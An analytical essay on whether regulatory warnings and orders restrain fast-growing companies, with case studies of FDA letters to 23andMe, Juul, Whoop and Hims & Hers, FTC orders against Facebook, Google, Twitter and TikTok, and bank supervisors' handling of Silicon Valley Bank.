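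Clinical trials offer better data. In *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters*, Jung, Swann and colleagues (2021) followed up 90 clinical investigators, the people who run drug trials at hospitals and clinics. All had received letters between October 2010 and September 2015 about significant violations. Some were warning letters, some were milder, and ten were notices that the FDA had begun proceedings to disqualify the investigator from receiving experimental drugs.

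By the time of the follow-up, 63 of the 90 had stopped running trials under the FDA's drug centre. The FDA re-inspected all 27 who continued. It found no violations at 16 and violations at the other 11, none serious enough to justify another letter of the same kind. Nine of the 11 had repeated an earlier type of mistake in a less serious form.

This is the best record in any of the follow-up studies, though it probably overstates the letters' effect. The researchers worked for the FDA office that handles these cases. Investigators often leave the field even without a warning letter, and 17 of the 63 had retired or resigned, while the FDA had disqualified another eight. An inspection also covers only one period. Still, the FDA checked every investigator who continued, which it failed to do for food plants and made little attempt to do for vape shops.

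Whether a firm obeys seems to depend mostly on how much it loses by complying and whether it expects to need something the FDA can withhold. Most vape sellers complied when they could keep the product, but far fewer did when they had to give it up. Investigators and drug manufacturers cannot carry on for long without the FDA's approval, so an unresolved letter can hurt them more than correcting the problem would. This evidence suggests that firms are least likely to obey when their growth depends on the product in the letter and they need nothing else from the agency.

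## What have FDA letters done to fast-growing companies?

If warning letters work best on firms that need something else from the FDA, a company's dependence on the agency may matter more than its growth. Four prominent companies received letters while they were expanding, and their responses partly test this idea. The genetic testing company 23andMe stopped selling the product at issue within about two weeks. Juul withdrew the advertising the FDA objected to, but by then its revenue exceeded $1 billion a year. Whoop, which makes fitness bands, refused to remove a disputed feature and kept it. Hims & Hers, which sells prescription drugs online, launched a bolder product five months after its letter, then withdrew it within days when the FDA threatened to act.

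These disputes are well documented because they made the news, so they cannot supply the missing compliance rate for fast-growing firms.

### 23andMe: four years of talks, then a letter

23andMe sells reports based on DNA from saliva samples that customers mail in. By November 2013 its health reports covered 254 diseases and conditions, including inherited breast cancer risk and likely response to drugs such as warfarin, a blood thinner. The FDA considered the service a medical device that needed its authorization. It worried that a false alarm about breast cancer could lead a healthy woman to have surgery, and that a wrong warfarin report could lead a patient to change the dose.

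The FDA's warning letter, *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013), describes more than four years of attempts to bring the company into compliance. Since July 2009, the agency had held more than 14 meetings and calls with 23andMe and exchanged hundreds of emails. In 2012, the company asked the FDA to clear several tests as equivalent to products already legally on sale. It failed to supply the extra data the FDA requested, so the agency treated the applications as withdrawn. The FDA heard nothing from the company after May 2013. Meanwhile, 23andMe kept adding to its list of health reports and began advertising on television.

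The FDA gives no sales figures for 23andMe, so the company's growth rate is less certain than Juul's. But the agency clearly thought 23andMe was trying to expand its customer base before it had permission to sell the product.

On 22 November 2013 the FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing its service immediately. Three days later the company acknowledged that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication (23andMe, 2013). In early December it stopped selling health reports to new customers but kept selling ancestry reports. The company had continued marketing the service during four years of talks with the FDA, but it complied with a direct public demand in about two weeks.

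23andMe probably found the demand hard to resist because it had already asked the FDA to clear some of its tests, so it could not easily argue that the agency had no authority over them. It also wanted to sell health reports in future, and its ancestry business gave it something to sell in the meantime.

23andMe returned to the health market after two years of discussions with the FDA, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA Points To Premarket Clearance For Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests*. It now focused on carrier screening, which tells people whether they have a gene variant that could cause disease in their children. The FDA had authorized the company's first such test, for a rare disorder called Bloom syndrome, in February 2015. 23andMe had replaced a broad set of unauthorized reports with a narrower set that the FDA had agreed to, so the letter seems to have changed how the company developed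 its products as well as stopping a sale.

### Juul: the letter came after the growth

Juul went on sale in June 2015. A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee obtained Juul's revenue figures for its first three years and published them in February 2024. Kumar's *Altria says Juul sales skyrocket to $1 billion in 2018* reports the first official figure for 2018, and the news report *F.D.A. Orders Juul to Stop Selling E-Cigarettes* gives revenue for 2019 and 2021.

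| Year | Juul's revenue | What the FDA did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $5.1 million | Had no authority over e-cigarettes yet |
| 2016 | $32.2 million | Extended its authority to e-cigarettes and gave existing sellers about two years to apply for authorization |
| 2017 | $215.9 million | Moved the deadline from August 2018 to August 2022 |
| 2018 | More than $1 billion | Requested documents, inspected Juul's headquarters and demanded a plan to reduce use by minors |
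| 2019 | $2 billion | Sent the warning letter in September |
| 2021 | $1.3 billion | Was reviewing Juul's application |

The 2016 rule made any e-cigarette without FDA authorization unlawful, but the agency chose not to enforce this while companies prepared their applications. In 2017 it gave them four more years and said products could stay on sale until it had reviewed them. Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco centre, told the Senate investigators that surveys up to 2017 had shown vaping among young people falling or levelling off. He said he would not have extended the deadline if he had seen the next survey. The share of high school students who vaped rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 20.8 percent in 2018.

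The extensions, which the Senate committee blames for letting Juul and others sell with little oversight, may explain less of Juul's growth than that criticism suggests. Under the original timetable, Juul could have applied in August 2018 and stayed on sale during the review for another year, until August 2019. That was only a month before the warning letter and well after its revenue passed $1 billion. An earlier deadline would still have forced the company to produce evidence about its product sooner.

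Another decision in 2016 may have mattered more. White House officials removed a provision from the FDA's rule that would have taken flavoured e-cigarettes off the market until the agency authorized them. They did so because the provision would have hurt small vape shops, the evidence that flavours attracted children was still limited, and some adults seemed to be using flavoured products to quit smoking. They also feared that a court would strike down the whole rule. Waiting for better evidence is defensible in a stable market, but Juul's revenue rose more than sixfold in 2017, and its mango and mint flavours went on to make up 70 percent of its sales.

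The FDA first seriously threatened Juul a year before the warning letter, and Tobacco Tactics' *JUUL Labs* gives the sequence of events. On 12 September 2018 the agency gave Juul and four other manufacturers 60 days to present plans for keeping their products away from minors, or it would reconsider its decision to let them sell without authorization. Later that month inspectors arrived unannounced at Juul's headquarters and took documents. On 13 November Juul said it would stop selling flavoured pods in more than 90,000 shops and close its social media accounts.

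Juul kept selling the flavours on its own website, which checked customers' ages. This was a real concession, but revenue still roughly doubled in 2019. In December 2018 the tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul, so the FDA's threat evidently did not deter the largest investor. When Juul stopped selling its fruit flavours altogether in 2019, many customers switched to mint, and Juul ended mint sales later that year.

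In the warning letter *JUUL Labs, Inc* (2019), dated 9 September, the FDA accused the company of presenting its e-cigarettes as safer than cigarettes without permission. The evidence included congressional testimony that a Juul representative had told school students the product was "totally safe". The FDA ordered Juul to correct the violations and gave it 15 working days to explain how it would do so, but did not order it to stop selling e-cigarettes.

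Sixteen days after the FDA's letter, Juul replaced its chief executive and suspended its broadcast, print and digital advertising in the United States. Schumaker (2019), in *Juul CEO steps down amid vaping controversy*, reports that the suspension included "Make the Switch", a campaign that the FDA said broke the marketing rules. Juul appears to have complied quickly on the violation named in the letter and gone further than it had to.

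The letter was one of several pressures on Juul that month. Doctors had linked vaping to hundreds of lung injuries and 11 deaths. Massachusetts had just banned all vaping products for four months, New York and Michigan had banned flavoured ones, and the Trump administration had announced a national flavour ban two days after the letter. Juul's incoming chief executive said under-age use and declining public confidence had put the company's future at risk. A letter about safety claims would probably not have produced the same response a year earlier.

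Juul's growth did end. Fortune (2022) describes Juul as in retreat since 2019, no longer selling most of its flavours or advertising in the US. Its share of convenience store sales fell from 74 percent in May 2019 to 26 percent in March 2023.

Much of the demand for fruit flavours moved to other companies. Puff Bar, a brand of disposable e-cigarettes that appeared in 2019, had sales of more than $3 million a week by the following spring. It suspended US sales in July 2020, a week before the FDA sent it a warning letter. New owners relaunched the brand in February 2021 with synthetic nicotine, which the FDA had no power to regulate until Congress changed the law in 2022. Puff Bar was the most popular e-cigarette among American students in 2021 and 2022.

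Juul applied for authorization in July 2020, and the FDA took almost two years to refuse. On 23 June 2022 it ordered Juul to take all its products off the market because the company had not provided enough evidence about their toxicity. A federal appeals court blocked the order the next day. Within two weeks the FDA had also suspended it, saying the application raised scientific issues that needed more review. The agency was still reporting on that review two years later (FDA, 2024).

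In July 2025 the FDA authorized Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol pods. Juul had stayed on the market throughout the five years since its application. The FDA concluded that the benefit to smokers outweighed the risk to young people, relying partly on a two-year study in which many adult smokers switched completely from cigarettes. ABC News' *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology* (2026) reports that the FDA authorized a new model in August 2026. By then Juul had paid roughly $3 billion to settle government and private lawsuits over teenage use.

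### Whoop: refusing until the guidance changed

Whoop's bands measure sleep, heart rate and physical strain. In 2025, without FDA authorization, the company was also selling a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gives wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. Whoop is harder to classify as fast-growing than Juul because the record of its dispute with the FDA contains no growth figures. The record does show the company expanding from consumer technology into functions that the FDA regards as medical.

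FDA officials met Whoop on 15 and 27 May 2025 and repeatedly told the company that its feature was a medical device. Whoop disagreed, citing an exemption from the device rules for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

The FDA rejected this argument in its warning letter of 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It considered any blood pressure estimate inherently connected to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimers the company added. Whoop's display also used colours to show a target range. The FDA worried that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment for hypertension. It asked Whoop to act promptly and reply within 15 business days, and threatened seizure, an injunction or fines if the company did not address the matter.

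The agency moved quickly by its own standards. It sent the letter 60 days after the first meeting and, as Li and Gibbs note, posted it online within a day. A month later, Whoop said publicly that it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The company continued selling while it contested the demand.

Whoop had a better legal argument than most of the vape shops that ignored their letters. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025) places Whoop's products in a "gray area" between step counters and devices that analyse heart rhythms. Political support for wearables may also have encouraged the company. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger note in *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025) that less than a month before the letter, Health Secretary Robert F.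 Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance that, as Healthcare Dive explains, would exempt more wearable features from oversight. In June the agency closed its Whoop case, 338 days after the warning. The close-out letter, FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), cites the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the feature and its labelling. Whoop told Fierce Biotech that these changes were "purely visual" and did not affect the feature's benefits.

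The FDA said only that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version, and did not concede that the feature had never been a medical device. But Whoop kept the function that the agency had called unlawful, and the FDA changed its position more than the company did. Anyone who measures compliance by counting close-out letters would record this case as a success. The company's refusal may have done its customers little harm if the new guidance is right about the risk, but if the FDA was right in 2025, people with hypertension had access to an unauthorized device for the whole dispute.

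### Hims & Hers and the sellers of compounded drugs

Pharmacies can legally compound some drugs, which means mixing them for patients without FDA approval of the finished product. Online companies have used this to sell cheaper versions of popular weight-loss drugs. On 9 September 2025, President Trump ordered the health department to act against misleading drug advertisements. The FDA's drug centre issued 66 warning letters the same day, mostly to online pharmacies and sellers of compounded drugs. Li and Gibbs found that the entire agency had averaged about 51 letters a month that year and that its previous record for a single day was 29.

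A regulator can reach an industry before its largest companies grow much further by mailing many warning letters at once. It then has dozens of cases to check at the same time. The FDA can send 66 similar letters in a day, but it has to look at each seller's website, and perhaps its pharmacy, to find out who complied.

Hims & Hers, which had reported 69 percent revenue growth in 2024, to about $1.5 billion, received one of the letters. The FDA objected to claims on the company's website that its compounded semaglutide had the same active ingredient as the approved drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, because such claims implied that the products were equivalent. Since the demand concerned advertising, a company could meet it by rewriting a web page and continue to sell the drug.

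In early February 2026, Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill at an introductory price of $49. The next day, the FDA announced that it intended to restrict the ingredients used in mass-marketed copies of approved weight-loss drugs. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill two days after the launch. The company also faced a legal threat from Novo Nordisk, the maker of Wegovy, so the FDA's announcement may not fully explain the withdrawal. Hims & Hers did not withdraw its compounded injections.

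The September letter evidently had not persuaded Hims & Hers to avoid conduct that concerned the FDA. The company changed its plans over a weekend because of a threat to its supplies and a possible lawsuit.

### Why the companies responded differently

| Company | Did it need FDA authorization? | How clear was the rule? | What did the FDA do after the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23andMe | Yes, to sell health reports again | Clear enough that the company had already applied | Negotiated, then authorized a narrower product |
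| Juul | Yes, to remain on the market | Clear on safety claims, but policy on flavours and deadlines kept changing | Refused its application, suspended the refusal, then authorized some products |
| Whoop | Disputed for blood pressure | Unclear | Changed its guidance and closed the case |
| Hims & Hers | Not for properly compounded drugs | Fairly clear on advertising, more disputed on large-scale compounding | Threatened to restrict ingredients |

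Dependence on the FDA helps explain why 23andMe gave in, but it explains Whoop's behaviour less well. Whoop refused the agency's demand even though it had reason to want a good relationship with the FDA. The company's band also records electrocardiograms and detects irregular heart rhythms, which are functions much closer to those of conventional medical devices.

One possible reason is that the FDA did not connect the dispute to anything else Whoop wanted, whereas it can hold back a drug maker's new approvals. In its letter to Whoop, the FDA threatened enforcement in general terms and reminded the company that other agencies might consider the violation when awarding federal contracts, but it did not threaten to withhold authorization for other features. A company's need for a regulator's approval gives the regulator leverage only if the company expects that approval to be withheld over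 the dispute.

An unclear rule also makes it easier for a company to refuse. Whoop could tell customers and investors that it had an honest disagreement with the FDA about a definition. 23andMe, which had applied for clearance and then abandoned the process, would have struggled to say the same. But a clear rule was not enough to make 23andMe obey. The FDA had been explaining its position to the company for years before it sent the letter.

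Companies probably responded more to what the FDA seemed ready to do next than to the wording of its letters. Juul made its first large concession when the FDA threatened its permission to stay on the market, and Hims & Hers withdrew its pill when the agency threatened the supply of ingredients. Whoop defied the FDA, and the agency did not publicly follow through on its threat of seizure, an injunction or fines.

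A regulator can lose this kind of leverage by waiting. Juul was a $32 million business in the year the White House let flavoured e-cigarettes stay on sale. By the time the FDA ordered it to stop selling, it had become a billion-dollar business.

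## Have FTC orders restrained growing technology companies?

Whoop kept its blood pressure feature partly because the FDA never followed through on its threats. An FTC order should make a threat more credible, because violating the order can bring civil penalties. Google, Twitter and Facebook came under FTC orders in 2011 or 2012, and all three later paid penalties for allegedly violating them. Google paid ten months after its order, Facebook after seven years and Twitter after 11. By the time Facebook and Twitter paid, their annual revenues had grown 11-fold and almost 50-fold, respectively.

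All three orders failed at least once, so these cases cannot show how often companies obey one.

### Why a first offence often costs nothing

The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices without listing them, so a company may not know in advance that a practice is unlawful. Congress therefore set no fine for most first offences, and a first case often ends with only new duties for the company.

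For about four decades, the FTC could soften this problem by asking federal judges to make companies give back what they had earned, under a section of the Act that lets judges issue permanent injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this section does not cover repayment, reasoning that an injunction stops future conduct and does not make up for past conduct. The case concerned a lower court's order that Scott Tucker pay $1.27 billion because his payday lending businesses had misled borrowers about what their loans would cost.

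The FTC can still recover money for customers, but usually more slowly. If the company broke a specific rule, the agency can sue for refunds directly. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The risk of having to repay everything was enough to stop the company in the earlier example, whose earnings double every year, but *AMG* weakened that threat for many first offences.

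Facebook settled its first case ten years before the ruling, so the ruling does not explain why the company paid nothing. In The Regulatory Review's *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga*, Rohit Chopra, who joined the FTC as a commissioner in 2018, blames commissioners from both parties for relying heavily on settlements without money or an admission of fault. Refunds would also have been hard to calculate, because Facebook's users had not paid for the service.

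### Facebook under its first order

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook agreed to a 20-year consent order, which became final in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misleading users about their privacy and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme, which outside assessors would check every two years.

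The FTC later alleged that Facebook began breaking the order within months. When a Facebook user installed an app made by another company, the developer could collect data about the user's friends, including friends who had chosen stricter privacy settings. Facebook had added a notice about this to its main privacy page in May 2012. According to the FTC, Facebook removed the notice four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data. Facebook then launched tools that it said would help people manage their privacy, but it did not mention in them that apps installed by friends could still collect their data.

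In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access. It gave developers with existing apps another year, but secretly let dozens of them continue after that. The FTC alleged that the sharing lasted until at least June 2018. It also accused Facebook of enforcing its developer rules inconsistently, often depending on whether Facebook profited from its dealings with the developer.

The outside assessments did not stop any of this. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook had hired as its assessor, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained Facebook users' data collected through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people had taken the quiz, which also collected data on their friends, for a total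 of roughly 87 million profiles. The FTC opened an investigation that month.

### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty worldwide. Because the company settled, no court decided whether it had broken the order.

The penalty equalled 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. Bendix and MacKay, in *Fox in the Henhouse*, put it at 23 percent of that year's profit. But the alleged violations had run for more than five years, and the penalty was only about 9 percent of the roughly $56 billion in profit that Facebook reported in its annual reports for 2013 to 2018. It would have taken nearly all of the company's $5.1 billion revenue in 2012, the year it removed the privacy notice, but Facebook had grown so much by 2018 that the penalty amounted to about a month of sales.

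A better test would compare the fine with what Facebook gained from the violation, but nobody has established that amount. Only part of Facebook's revenue depended on letting developers collect friends' data. The gain may still have been large. Bendix and MacKay cite internal records showing that apps without access to user data tended to fail, which made Facebook less attractive to users.

The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a more demanding one, again for 20 years. Facebook had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme met the order's requirements. A false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. The company had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or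 more users within 30 days of discovering it. To address the weakness in the earlier assessments, the new order required assessors to do their own testing rather than rely mainly on what managers told them.

The FTC's commissioners approved the deal three to two. Chopra voted against it, objecting that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect and what to do with it, as long as it documented its decisions. The settlement also protected Zuckerberg and other executives from liability for past violations. According to Chopra, a senior FTC official largely admitted that the commissioners had given up seeking Zuckerberg's testimony in exchange for a higher fine.

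Chopra thinks repeat offenders need changes to their structure or to the incentives that led them to break the law. He also thinks such changes are easier to police. A regulator can enforce a ban on collecting a certain kind of data just by finding out whether the company collects it, but to check whether a privacy committee does its job, the regulator has to read the committee's paperwork and judge whether its reviews were honest.

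The three commissioners in the majority answered that a court would probably have given the FTC less, after years of litigation. This was a serious point, since judges may hesitate to redesign a business because it misled its users. But even if the FTC could not have won more in court, Chopra could still be right about what would have changed Facebook's behaviour.

The new order imposed substantial costs. Meta, formerly Facebook, said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. If that is accurate, compliance has cost more than the fine, although the spending does not show that users' data is safer.

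A state court recently penalized Meta over the same scandal. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026) reports that a jury found Meta liable for more than 43 million violations of New Mexico law, and that a judge imposed the $25 billion penalty in October. That is about $580 per violation, and five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country. Meta says it will appeal, and the judgment came more than eight years after the scandal broke.

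### The attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC said Meta had failed to comply fully with the new order and had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed much stronger restrictions, which would have stopped Meta from making money from data it collected about users under 18, even after they became adults, and from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied.

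The second proposal is close to what Chopra had asked for. Unlike a one-off fine, a ban on new products would cost a growing company more the longer it took to comply.

Meta (2024) answered that the alleged violations were technical errors it had disclosed itself, and that the FTC was going back on the 2019 bargain. It also argued that the FTC had no authority to rewrite the order. The commissioners rejected this argument in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. The Republican commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who later chaired the agency, agreed with that result. He pointed out that changing an order does not force a company to obey it, so the FTC was not enforcing the old order by proposing a new one.

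The courts have taken much longer. In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the FTC's case, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional challenges was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024). But in May 2025 an appeals court ruled that a federal district court could consider Meta's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Meta then asked the district court again to stop the FTC. The government argued in reply that Meta had settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

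Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that on 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer told the judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. Three and a half years after proposing restrictions on Meta, the FTC had not put them into effect. In the first two of those years, 2023 and 2024, Meta's annual revenue rose from $117 billion to $165 billion. The delay now matters for AI too, because the outcome could bar Meta from training AI on minors' personal data, as *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) notes.

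### Google, Twitter and TikTok

Google's order followed complaints about Buzz, a social network built into Gmail in 2010 that could reveal whom people emailed most. The order barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. The FTC alleged that within months Google was telling users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its advertising cookies, while bypassing those settings to place them. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability. The penalty was the largest at the time for violating an FTC order, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's revenue.

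Twitter signed its FTC order after hackers took control of accounts in 2009. According to the FTC, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses from 2013 to 2019 to secure their accounts, and then used them to target advertising. More than 140 million users supplied this information. Twitter disclosed the practice in October 2019 and paid $150 million in May 2022.

| Company | Order became final | Penalty | Time from order to penalty | Penalty as a share of the previous year's revenue |
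|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | $22.5 million, August 2012 | 10 months | 0.06% |
| Facebook | August 2012 | $5 billion, July 2019 | 7 years | 9% |
| Twitter | March 2011 | $150 million, May 2022 | 11 years | 3% |

The FTC moved quickly against Google, but the fine was trivial for a company of its size. Facebook and Twitter paid larger shares of their revenue, but only after the conduct had continued for years.

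TikTok grew even faster under its order. In February 2019 its predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million to settle charges that it had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent. In this case the FTC could seek a penalty for a first offence because a specific children's privacy law applied. The court order required the company to obey that law in future and to take down videos made by children under 13. TikTok later told a court that its monthly users in the United States had risen from about 27 million in February 2019 to 92 million by June 2020. The Justice Department sued it in 2024 for violating the same law. By then a $5.7 million penalty would have been trivial for a company of TikTok's size. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay up to $400 million.

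### Why Apple complied and Facebook did not

An FTC warning worked better on Apple than on Facebook, even though Apple could easily have afforded a fine. Bendix and MacKay studied both companies' conduct from 2010 to 2020 using process tracing, in which researchers reconstruct a sequence of decisions to see what caused each one. Both companies had to police the developers of apps on their platforms. Apple eventually stopped developers from tricking children into spending money, while Facebook let them keep taking users' data.

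Bendix and MacKay think the difference came from who could see the violation. Parents found the charges on their credit card bills, including $2,600 from one game, and complained to Apple and then to journalists. The news coverage drew in Congress and the FTC. If Apple let the problem return, it could expect new complaints and then another investigation. Facebook's users had no similar record of violations to check. Zuckerberg wrote in an internal email that he could not think of a case in which leaked data had caused the company a real problem.

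Apple, however, changed course only in 2013, after the FTC had announced investigations. National news stories about the charges had appeared in December 2010, and in early 2012 the FTC had told app stores to do more. Ten months after that, the share of children's games offering in-app purchases had risen from 11 to 30 percent. In 2013 Apple settled with parents and began explaining the purchases on screen. In 2014 it accepted a 20-year FTC order and agreed to pay customers $32.5 million.

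Comparing Google and Twitter provides a rough check on this explanation, since both were accused of privacy violations. An outside researcher detected Google's cookies by examining what its websites did to the browser. He published his findings in February 2012, and Google paid six months later. Outsiders could not see how Twitter used phone numbers inside its advertising system, and that practice lasted six years. Whether outsiders can detect a violation may therefore matter more than whether it involves fraud or privacy.

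Money could also explain the contrast. Apple collected 30 percent of each sale, but it could lose the income from children's accidental purchases without changing its business. User data was much more important to Facebook, which earned nearly all its revenue from advertising. With only two companies in the study, it is hard to separate the effects of exposure and the cost of obeying. The vape shops were also more willing to obey when they could keep their product, although anyone could see what they sold.

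Either explanation is a problem for a regulator that relies on an order to control a company whose violations are hidden and profitable. The FTC cannot watch many such companies. Bendix and MacKay put its 2019 budget at $311 million and its staff at about 1,100, to cover consumer protection across nearly every industry. Facebook's penalty was 16 times that budget.

### How precise and how long should an order be?

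Companies have legitimate complaints about FTC orders too. After a file containing data on about 9,300 patients ended up on a file-sharing network, the FTC ordered LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. LabMD fought the order, and in 2018 a federal appeals court threw it out because it did not tell the company to stop any particular practice. A judge asked to punish a violation would have had no clear standard for what counted as reasonable. The ruling came too late to save the business, which had stopped taking new samples in 2014.

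The FTC has since written more specific security orders. Specific orders are fairer to companies and easier to enforce, but they can also be easier to work around. If the 2012 Facebook order had banned only the sharing of friends' data, it would not have applied when the company later allegedly used phone numbers collected for security to target advertising.

Specific requirements also go out of date. In Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), John Villafranco, a lawyer who defends companies against the FTC, cites a 2004 order requiring AOL to obtain customers' consent by first-class mail. The FTC's administrative orders last 20 years, and federal court orders have no end date. Villafranco proposes five to ten years for both. He estimates that compliance often costs a business tens of millions of dollars over the life of an order, and points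 out that 86 percent of recent Consumer Financial Protection Bureau orders expire after five years.

His best evidence is a count of the cases the FTC brought against companies and people already under its orders. There were at least 21 from January 2018 to May 2025. Twelve of them came within five years of the order and 17 within ten, which suggests that few orders need to last more than ten years.

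However, the count measures when the FTC acted, and hidden violations are discovered late. A five-year order on Facebook would have expired in August 2017, seven months before the Cambridge Analytica stories. A five-year order on Twitter would have expired in 2016, while the company was still using phone numbers collected for security for advertising. Ten-year orders would have covered both companies' alleged violations in full. The FTC could instead start with a short term and extend it if the company breaks the order. Villafranco notes that some Federal Communications Commission orders already last three years, with a possible fourth after a violation. Companies that comply would avoid a longer order, but somebody would still have to discover a violation before the order expired.

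The FTC could shorten its orders without writing a new rule, because the 20-year term comes from a policy statement it issued in 1995.

### Ending orders early

The FTC has withdrawn at least one order against an AI company. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words. In 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews with it, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. Ferguson and another Republican commissioner dissented, objecting that the agency was punishing a company for a tool that other people might misuse. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set aside the Rytr order that December, about a year after making it final.

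AI companies can still face FTC orders despite the withdrawal. Under the same leadership, the FTC finalized an order in February 2025 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and another in August against Workado, which had claimed 98 percent accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text. Both cases concerned what a company told its customers about a product. Villafranco has also criticised older orders that required companies to delete algorithms built on data they had allegedly obtained unlawfully. He says the FTC's AI orders against Rite Aid and Weight Watchers may not reflect how the technology has developed.

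TikTok found it harder to escape its order, although it had the government's support. In *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, Shepardson (2026) reports that TikTok had to pay a quarter of its $400 million settlement only if a court ended the 2019 decree, which requires it to keep records and report to the government until 2029. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, calculates that this $100 million was about 17 times the original penalty. TikTok evidently expected the decree to be a burden, through either compliance work or the risk of further penalties.

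The Justice Department argued that TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had changed. Law360's *'So What?'* reports that Judge George Wu said the department had given him no information about why the decree should end. He rejected the settlement on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). The government needed a judge to agree because TikTok's decree came from a federal court, whereas the FTC had issued Rytr's order itself and could release the company by a vote of its own commissioners.

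## What happened when bank supervisors warned fast-growing banks?

The FTC often discovered violations years late because outsiders could not see them. Bank supervisors can see far more, because they read a bank's internal reports and question its managers. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which both grew very fast, still failed within two days of each other in March 2023. Examiners had been pointing out weaknesses at both since 2018, but GAO found that the Federal Reserve never completed an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank and that the FDIC acted against Signature only on the day before it closed.

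### Silicon Valley Bank, 2018 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. While venture capital was booming and interest rates were very low, its customers deposited the money they had raised, and the bank put much of it into long-term bonds. Its assets roughly tripled over 2019–2021, compared with median growth of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. Rising interest rates would reduce the bonds' market value. Customers also had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, because 94 percent of the bank's deposits had no government insurance (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*).

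According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, it issued findings on the bank's liquidity, or ability to pay out cash on demand, as early as 2018. But it rated the bank's liquidity "strong" and its parent company satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021.

In February 2021 the bank moved into the Federal Reserve's supervision programme for institutions with more than $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had about eight people supervising it day to day. In March the San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more, and officials in Washington approved them in June. The new team examined the bank's liquidity that autumn and sent it six findings on 2 November. The bank's stress tests, risk limits and plan for raising emergency cash all had serious weaknesses.

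On 31 May 2022 the team sent the bank three more findings, on its board, risk-management programme and internal audit, and marked them all for immediate attention. In July the bank became subject to a rule on liquidity stress tests and began repeatedly failing its own tests. Supervisors presented lower ratings to its board on 21 July and confirmed them in writing on 17 August. This was their first downgrade of the bank since at least 2017.

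They also began drafting an informal agreement with the bank. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the drafting started in July. Meanwhile, customers were withdrawing money. On 1 December the team warned senior officials in San Francisco and Washington that liquidity would be the bank's greatest exposure in a recession.

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and supervisors had still not delivered the agreement they had been working on for more than seven months.

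### The stricter rules came after the growth

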